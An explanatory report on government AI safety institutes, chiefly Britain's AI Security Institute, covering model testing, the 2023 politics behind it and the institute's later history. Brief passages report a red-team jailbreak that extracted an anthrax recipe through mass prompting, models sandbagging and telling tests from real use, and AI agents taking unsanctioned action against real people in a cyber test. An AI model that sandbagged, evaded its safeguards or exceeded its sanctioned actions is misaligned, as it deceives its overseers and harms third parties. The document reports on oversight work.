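# Government institutions for frontier AI safety research: taskforces, early access to models and the motives behind them

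## What are these institutions, and why do governments want to test AI models before release?

Since 2023, some governments have set up public bodies to study the most capable AI systems and test them for dangerous abilities, where possible before their developers release them. Britain was the first. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have followed, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

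The British and American bodies have the longest record of this work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name on 14 February 2025. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both depend on model developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to give them early access voluntarily.

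### Models, risks and tests

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Unlike a chess program, a single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter. A model that led the field in 2024 is no longer at the frontier, so an institute that wants to study frontier models has to keep obtaining new ones.

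*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, reports that the United States accounted for 64.5% of notable AI models in 2024 and China for 24.2%. Any other government that wants to test frontier models therefore relies mostly on foreign companies to grant access voluntarily.

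Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm. It can come from misuse, when someone uses a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological or chemical weapon. It can also come from a loss of human control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

The evidence for misuse is firmer. Developers' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Loss of control was more speculative when Britain took it up. In her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, the minister Michelle Donelan conceded that the existence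 of some risks was "more contentious and polarising". The worry is less speculative now. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Though far from a catastrophe, this is the kind of behaviour that raises concern about loss of control.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In one evaluation, AISI gives models a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, and measures how much of it they can complete. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish the attack much faster than a person, as reported in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

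Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. In the simplest case, the model refuses. When AISI's testers asked one chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, it said it could not help. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Testers call this kind of deliberate attack red-teaming.

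Ability and safeguards need separate tests. A model that has no useful information about anthrax is harmless in that respect even if its refusals are easy to bypass, but the danger from a model that has such information depends heavily on how well its refusals hold. Officials also learn more from a bad result than from a good one, because a red team that breaks a safeguard has proved that a weakness exists, while one that fails may have had too little time or access. Moreover, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have performed below their true ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging.

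### What developers know and officials do not

A developer about to release a model knows what data it was trained on, which safety problems came up in training and how it scored on internal tests. Officials generally learn these things only if the company tells them. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so a government that studies only public models does not see the most capable ones.

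Governments could in principle learn by building a frontier model themselves, but these institutes' budgets are too small. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, reports a budget of £66 million a year (a little under $90 million), which would not pay for one such model.

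Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, including protecting intellectual property and keeping their models secure, but it means outsiders must take a good deal on trust. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the top companies, that the field had no common standard of quality, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, told The New York Times that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the same imbalance of information wherever an industry researches the effects of its own technology.

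Developers also lack some knowledge that governments have, though this gap is smaller. Testers may need information that governments keep secret to find out whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, and the UK government argued for this reason that only governments can run national security evaluations. Developers therefore have a reason to cooperate even where no law requires it, because they can get expert criticism that they could not easily buy.

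Developers also decide when to release a model. A company that delays a launch for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, while much of the harm from a misused model would fall on people who never bought it. Legislation can't keep up easily, because a major law typically takes years and the best models improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may impose useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed.

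Governments test models before release to try to get some of the evidence sooner. At that stage a developer can still strengthen a filter, and a government can begin to prepare its defences. After release, a repair may disrupt the many businesses that rely on the model. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, other people can copy and alter the model, and the developer can't control what they do with it. Release may soon be too late a deadline for testing, however. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

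### Three remedies

Governments have responded by building expertise of their own, by obtaining early access to models, and by funding outside research. AISI does all three.

AISI gets its expertise mostly by hiring. It has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but low for the industry. According to The New York Times, many of the staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers, which its researchers need to run large experiments.

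Early access is of little use to a government that lacks such people, and without it they can test only public products. Accounts appear to differ on how much developers reveal along with the model. The AI Security Institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained. The two accounts may refer to different companies or different levels of detail. Either way, access to a model for testing does not give a government everything the developer knows about it.

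AISI also funds outside research, because a test can expose a weakness without showing how to fix it. The UK government accepted from the start that evaluations alone would not be enough, and asked AISI to support safety research that companies and universities were neglecting. AISI now says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants.

None of this changes who takes the decision to release. For that, the legal form of the public body matters.

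### Five kinds of public body

| Kind of body | Example | What it may do | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary taskforce | Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023 | Recruit experts quickly, start research and advise ministers for a limited period | None |
| Research institute inside a ministry | AISI | Test models that developers share, conduct and fund research, advise government | None |
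| Standards body | The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develop methods of measurement and technical standards, which bind companies only if a law or contract requires them | None of its own |
| Security agency | GCHQ, Britain's intelligence, security and cyber agency | Gather secret intelligence, assess threats and help to defend networks | No general power to license products |
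| Regulator | The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Make or enforce binding rules under powers that a law gives it | Depends on the law |

Actual institutions don't fit the table neatly. CAISSI tests models, as AISI does, and its parent is NIST, but its officials were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). AISI publishes research and software, as a university laboratory does, but shares some of its findings only with certain government agencies and companies. It has also moved towards the work of a standards body. In October 2026 it offered to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

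Regulators differ in how much power they have over new products. The American car-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. Carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets those standards, and the agency can order a recall if it does not. Medicines regulators have more power, because a company generally needs their approval before it can sell a new drug.

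Neither Britain nor the United States requires that sort of approval for frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an academic proposal, describes how it might work. Developers would share their safety tests, independent bodies such as the AI safety institutes would run their own, and regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the results were not good enough, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

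A testing institute, by contrast, usually cannot block a release. If AISI found a serious weakness the day before a launch, it could tell the developer, ministers and the security agencies, but the developer could still release the model. The UK government wrote in 2023 that AISI would not be responsible for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe". AISI described itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight", as quoted by the trade association techUK (2024). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it also has no legal power to compel access to a model. By August 2026, however, ministers had left open the possibility of a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

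### Timeline, April 2023 to December 2026

- **April 2023:** The British government announces the expert group that becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- **November 2023:** Britain and the United States each announce an AI Safety Institute.
- **February 2024:** AISI reports that it has begun to test models before release.
- **November 2024:** The two institutes publish a joint pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
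- **February 2025:** Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **April 2026:** AISI tests Anthropic's unreleased Mythos, the only non-American government body with access, according to The New York Times.
- **August 2026:** The White House completes a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, reports Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.
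- **September 2026:** The White House asks developers to withhold new models from AISI; access resumes after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, report Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*.
- **30 November 2026:** Prime Minister Andy Burnham warns MPs of a "dangerous tipping point" in AI, reports Self (2026), in *Burnham*.

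## Why did the British government take up catastrophic AI risk in 2023?

On 29 March 2023 the British government published its main policy paper on AI, which mentioned existential risk (the risk of human extinction) only once, briefly, in a box about monitoring. Seven months later, although no AI catastrophe had happened in the meantime, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the American vice-president, a Chinese delegation and the heads of leading AI companies at a summit on the dangers of frontier AI.

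### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a white paper, or formal policy statement, mostly about growth. Ministers proposed five principles, including fairness and safety, which existing regulators would apply without new laws or a new AI regulator. They thought it "premature" to regulate large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and feared that rules would stifle innovation. They classed existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) as "high impact but low probability", alongside biosecurity risks, and left it to a proposed central unit that would monitor all kinds of risks.

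Officials did promise to watch language models closely, and they raised the idea of making companies report models above a certain size. They were also preparing a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after general-purpose models that other businesses adapt to their own uses. The taskforce began as an industrial project to build British capability and capture the benefits of these models, though it would soon study catastrophic risk.

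Public warnings had already started. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and called for new regulators, outside audits and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Fortune (2023) reported that the institute's founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype.

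In mid-April Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, published an essay in the Financial Times about the race to "God-like AI". He meant a system that learns without supervision and can transform the world, and he thought it might make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He argued that a few private companies were deciding to take this risk on everyone's behalf and spending little on reducing it. In 2021 he had counted fewer than 100 researchers at the core laboratories working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wanted the most dangerous research confined to a secure site under intergovernmental control, modelled on the particle physics laboratory Cern. He also predicted that governments would probably not take the danger seriously until someone misused AI disastrously. In June the British government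 made him chair of its taskforce.

By then Sunak had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in the cabinet room on 24 May (TIME, *Ground zero for AI safety*, 2025). In a joint statement, the four men listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats" (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). The companies agreed to work with the taskforce, which now had £100 million.

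Six days later all three executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that underlies modern AI.

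In June Sunak announced an international summit. In September the taskforce added "Frontier AI" to its name, and the government decided to focus the summit on frontier models too. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but accepted no binding duties. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament lists more tangible results: an international science report led by Bengio, safety policies that companies had published at the government's urging, and the new AI Safety Institute.

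### A problem, a proposal and an opening

The American political scientist John Kingdon asked officials and lobbyists in Washington why governments take up one issue and ignore another that is just as serious. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix, often after a crisis or a striking new statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals for years, often before there is a problem for them to solve. The political stream includes elections, changes of minister and shifts in the national mood. Policy changes when the three streams meet and someone joins them together. Kingdon called the meeting a policy window and the people who use it policy entrepreneurs.

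Britain in 2023 fits this well. A few academics had long worried that AI could cause human extinction, but Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, recalled that the idea had been "very much on the fringes of credible discussion". Then ministers and voters could try ChatGPT and GPT-4 for themselves, and the letters and Hogarth's essay gave them a reason to see these systems as a sign of that danger. Otherwise, they might have treated a chatbot passing the bar exam as an issue for law schools rather than a catastrophic risk.

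Several proposals were already available. Kingdon found that ideas survive among specialists if they look workable, fit the values of the people in power and don't cost too much. A pause would have needed the consent of American companies or their government. Licensing frontier models would have needed an Act of Parliament and contradicted the white paper. A research taskforce needed neither foreign consent nor legislation, and ministers had already announced one, so they gave it a new purpose. Public funding for safety research was the part of the pause letter's requests that the government met.

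Sunak's position created a political opening. He had taken office in October 2022 after the collapse of Liz Truss's seven-week government, his party was far behind in the polls, and he had few achievements that people might remember. He had just created a department for science and technology, and he could hold a summit without a vote in Parliament. Hogarth helped connect concern about catastrophic AI risk to this opening, as did Matt Clifford, the chair of the government's research agency ARIA, who became Sunak's representative in preparing the summit.

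Kingdon's model fits nearly every policy that succeeds, because anyone looking back from a decision can find a problem, a proposal and an opening. It doesn't show how much each cause mattered. To judge that, it helps to ask which of the supposed causes had changed by May 2023 and which had been there all along.

### What changed, and what had been there all along

AI models had changed, and the timing is consistent with this having prompted the government to act. Sunak told The New York Times that the three executives had described AI's abilities as accelerating at a pace that "was surprising even to them". The newspaper traces the institute's origin to that meeting. This account is slightly too simple, since the taskforce had been funded a month earlier, but the meeting may well have helped to change the taskforce's purpose.

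The shock of the new models explains why AI rose up the agenda in 2023, but not why British ministers in particular saw a catastrophic risk in it. Every government saw the same products, and Italy's data protection authority responded to ChatGPT by blocking it for about a month over privacy.

Scientists' warnings come closer to explaining that. Hinton left Google in May so that he could speak freely, and the extinction statement made it hard to dismiss the worry as science fiction. Its organisers hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that respectable people can discuss, according to the post that announced it, *Statement on AI Extinction*. Sunak responded that he was looking at it very carefully. Yet his joint statement had mentioned existential threats six days before the extinction statement, which therefore reinforced a shift that had already begun.

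Scientists also disagreed about catastrophic risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, mocked the pause letter and called people with such fears "doomers". Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of the industry, founded a research institute that dismissed talk of dangerous God-like AI as hype. Eminent people took both sides, so a list of signatures doesn't explain why ministers believed the ones they did.

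Britain's wish to lead is the best-documented motive. The white paper said that leaving the European Union had freed the country to become an "AI superpower", and the May statement described Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill credited the prime minister with trying to lead globally, despite complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" focus. After the summit, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill listed Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen and Musk among the guests Sunak had secured.

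However, this ambition was just as strong in March, when ministers meant to lead through light regulation. It explains why Britain wanted a summit and a world-first institute, but it does much less to explain why they focused on catastrophic risk. The ambition may still have influenced the choice of subject. The European Union was two years into writing a general AI law, so Britain could hardly claim to be first on bias or consumer protection, but no government was ahead of it on frontier safety.

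The companies' interests are harder to determine. An essayist in Undark, a science magazine, argued that the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to worry about extinction because a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than fixing present harms would. The companies benefited in 2023 by gaining a government partner with technical expertise and no legal powers.

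But the government had ruled out early legislation in its white paper two months before the Downing Street meeting, so the executives can't have talked Sunak out of a law he was planning. At most they helped him keep to that position. The public record of the meeting is a joint statement, which doesn't show who brought up existential threats. The companies were also divided. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the extinction statement, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

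### The charge of capture

The remaining explanation involves the advisers and the donors who funded their field. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and one branch of it prioritizes preventing human extinction. The movement's donors had supported AI safety research long before ChatGPT was released. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds.

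In September 2023, after the taskforce named its first four partner organisations, reporters wrote that three of them had backing from effective-altruist donors. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The parent organisation of another partner, the testing group Arc Evals, had received $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $3.25 million from a fund that Tallinn set up. David Krueger, one of the taskforce's first two researchers, held a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant.

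The government had links of its own. In June Clifford had told an effective-altruist conference in London that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that depended mainly on Tallinn's fund, was lending its head of AI policy to the technology department one day a week. It had also given Downing Street a paper on licensing frontier models, written with academics and with staff from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

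The agenda could have become narrow, as this criticism claims, without any conspiracy or bad faith. Officials who know little about a new technology have to ask experts. If a few donors have funded most of the people who study extreme risks, officials will find those donors' grantees, each of whom seems to confirm what the others say. The same circle of donors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. Once ministers accept that the main danger lies in future frontier models, they need to consult the companies that build them, while people wronged by today's systems, such as job applicants rejected by a biased algorithm, have no obvious role in those discussions.

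AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) contains a version of this argument. The group takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that effective altruism and longtermism, a related school of thought concerned with the far future, get "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Some people who fear extinction also see a conflict of interest. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, called effective altruists' closeness to AI labs a "real regulatory capture story". Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had reservations about groups like his placing staff in government while they had such deep ties to the companies it might regulate.

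The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy, and Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees backed strong regulation over the industry's objections, but neither is neutral on the question. Hogarth, at least, made a real financial sacrifice by selling his Anthropic stake after he joined. The company was then worth about $4 billion, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. His essay is also evidence against the theory that he represented the industry's interests, because he wanted its most advanced work taken out of private hands.

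Critics also disagree about whose interests the money serves. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global campaign of fear that was hurting American AI, according to Fortune (2025). He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show what the foundation's grants did. His accusation is also hard to reconcile with the criticism that the grants help AI companies, because turning the public against AI would probably hurt those companies.

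The dates matter more than these denials. Most of the appointments and partnerships that reporters found came between June and September, after Sunak had already put his name to the phrase "existential threats". They are good evidence of who shaped and carried out the agenda, but weaker evidence of why he adopted it. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher and effective altruist, pointed out that groups like his had petitioned the government for years, and doubted that they had become any better at it: "I just think the world's gotten worse." That seems largely right. The networks had supplied people, proposals and a vocabulary for years without much effect, until the new models made ministers want them.

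### Did distant risks crowd out present harms?

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, applies a basic rule of risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. By that rule, the white paper's description of a risk as "high impact but low probability" is a reason to study it. The rule doesn't determine how much attention the risk should get, or what should get less attention as a result.

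In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into steps. According to this argument, talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. These effects are said to draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

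Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument. They consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the investment, and note that tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They concede that some trade-offs are real, because removing bias from training data, for example, may not reduce the risk of extinction. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the bigger weakness in applying their analysis to Britain is that their evidence about legislation is American.

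In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

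The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

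| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 (3,000 Americans) | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 (4,800 Americans) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 (1,500 Britons, 1,500 Americans) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
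| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction, and it didn't recur in the larger third study, where every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. However, the one result that did suggest distraction came from the only study with British participants, so Britons might react a little differently.

These experiments measured how individuals reacted to a few headlines at one sitting. A minister has a fixed budget and limited hours, and may have to drop one issue to take up another even if the public can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

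Britain's record is mixed on whether the focus on catastrophic risk drew attention away from present harms. In February 2024 ministers announced £10 million, a tenth of the taskforce's starting budget, to help existing regulators, who handle most present harms, build up their expertise in AI. In its white paper, the government had also expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the five principles, including fairness, once parliamentary time allowed. Sunak's government lost office in July 2024 without having done so. Critics of the frontier agenda would have predicted both the small sum and the lack of a legal duty. But ministers had chosen to do without new law in March 2023, before they took up catastrophic risk, so the new agenda can at most have made it easier for them to keep to that choice.

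## How did Britain turn a taskforce into a permanent institute?

Ian Hogarth has chaired the same organisation under four names. When he became chair in June 2023, it was the Foundation Model Taskforce, two months old, with £100 million and a brief to help Britain adopt AI. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April. The organisation is now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff, and belongs to a different department.

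### From taskforce to institute

On 7 September 2023 ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk", as they told the UK Parliament. The AI Safety Institute replaced it in November. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute would continue the safety research, while DSIT kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability. The jobs DSIT kept were closer to the purpose ministers had announced in April, and safety was a purpose they had added later.

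Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, as Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. Hogarth (2024) nevertheless presented the decision to continue the work on a longer-term basis as an outcome of the summit in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*. When Sunak made the announcement, the taskforce was about 18 weeks old and had not yet shown its first research results, so he was relying more on the people it had hired than on anything they had found.

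The institute is permanent only in a loose sense. It is a directorate of a government department, not a body created by Act of Parliament, so a prime minister can move, rename or close it without new legislation.

The progress reports, together with DSIT (2026), the department's annual report for 2025–26, give an outline of its growth:

| Date | Name at the time | Researchers | Combined frontier AI experience | Partner organisations |
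|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | 1 in all of DSIT | 3 years | None announced |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Not published | Over 50 years | 4 |
| October 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Not published | 150 years | 11 |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | 23 | 168 years | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Over 30 | Not published | Not published |
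| March 2026 | AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | Not published | Not published |

Hogarth wrote that the taskforce would hold itself accountable for progress by tracking its researchers' combined experience. That measure suited an organisation that had nothing else to count yet, but it rewards hiring senior people whether or not they stay or produce anything useful. Two of the early recruits Hogarth announced, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, had left or were leaving by February 2024. His fourth report, three months later, replaced the figure with a list of products, including Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations.

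### A start-up inside a ministry

Hogarth called the taskforce "a start-up inside government". The Treasury controlled its spending as it did for the rest of DSIT, and the department's ministers answered for it in Parliament. It had more freedom in other ways, starting with who ran it.

Hogarth had invested in AI companies and knew the researchers he needed to hire, but he admitted that he was still learning how the civil service worked. The government paired him with Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ sat on an advisory board, so the taskforce could consult both leading scientists and the intelligence agencies.

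Having an outside chair helped mostly with recruitment. In July 2023 one candidate told Hogarth, "I don't know if you'll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving." Irving was leading a safety team at Google DeepMind at the time, but by February 2024 he had joined as a research director, alongside Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield of Oxford. Jade Leung had already come from OpenAI, and she became chief technology officer in May 2024.

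Hogarth also reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which is unusual for someone running a team of this size. Downing Street wanted the taskforce to succeed. Sunak's office let the taskforce have Ilott, and the office's data science team helped provide computing infrastructure. The institute outlasted Sunak despite its close ties to him. Keir Starmer, who replaced him in July 2024, kept it and later made Leung his adviser on AI. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, has kept it too.

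Pay was a harder problem. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The AI Security Institute did get some room to pay more. For example, it advertised one research post as outside the pay framework for the civil service's digital staff because of the expertise the job requires.

The hiring process was an obstacle. In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help in hiring specialists faster, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The AI Security Institute can now hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, whereas its other recruits must meet the usual nationality rules. Its interviewers don't demand the rigid answer formats common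 in government. These concessions were made within the civil service system, and the institute's adverts still list selection criteria in accordance with the Commission's rules.

The concessions helped the institute hire more than 100 technical staff, but they don't guarantee those staff will stay. Some employees described their time there to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. When they do, the institute has to replace them while competing with employers that still pay more.

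Without enough computing power, a team with full access to a model may still be unable to retrain it or run large experiments on its inner workings. In October 2023 the taskforce announced that it had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. DSIT dates its launch to July 2025. The machine belongs to a national pool for researchers rather than to the institute, but the institute doesn't need to rely on AI companies' computers for retraining and large experiments.

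Ministers chose to create a research body and leave regulation for later. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth repeated the white paper's case against early rules. The choice also made the institute easier for industry to support. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis praised it, as did Yann LeCun, who had mocked fears of catastrophe but hoped it would bring "hard data" to a field "rife with wild speculations". The three would probably not all have endorsed a body that could block their products. But the choice meant that the institute could test only what developers agreed to share.

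### What the 2025 change of name removed

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", eWeek reported. When the institute launched in 2023, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

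Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". DSIT's examples of these risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which it would run with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle gave an economic reason for the change too, saying it would help "unleash AI and grow the economy" (SecurityInformed, 2025).

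Critics thought the government was losing interest in harm to ordinary people. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quoted the technology site The Register, which summed up the new policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI" so long as nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. Critics were more suspicious because Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI.

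Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". He was mostly right, even though the institute was dropping a subject from its remit, because it had already narrowed its work. In 2023 the taskforce had recruited Chowdhury to evaluate social harms and brought in a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to help develop social evaluations. By February 2024 Chowdhury was leaving. The institute still planned to test "societal impacts", but Hogarth described these as the effects of interacting with AI and the tasks people use it for, and did not mention bias.

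Much of the social research continued after the institute was renamed. Its May 2025 research agenda covered societal disruption and the manipulation of opinions, as well as keeping AI under human control (techUK, 2025). The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how they persuade people. A job advert from the AI Security Institute also lists loss of control among the risks it studies, so its work on "security" is not limited to threats from criminals and hostile states.

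The critics have a point about bias, which is clearly the subject that lost out. A biased hiring algorithm does not threaten national security, so it now falls to the existing regulators. A specialist institute can reasonably choose a few subjects and study them well, but that is a reason to fund work on bias properly somewhere else, which the announcement did not do.

### The institute in late 2026

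In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services moved too, according to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI's page on the government website confirms the institute's move, although its own site still placed it in DSIT at the end of November.

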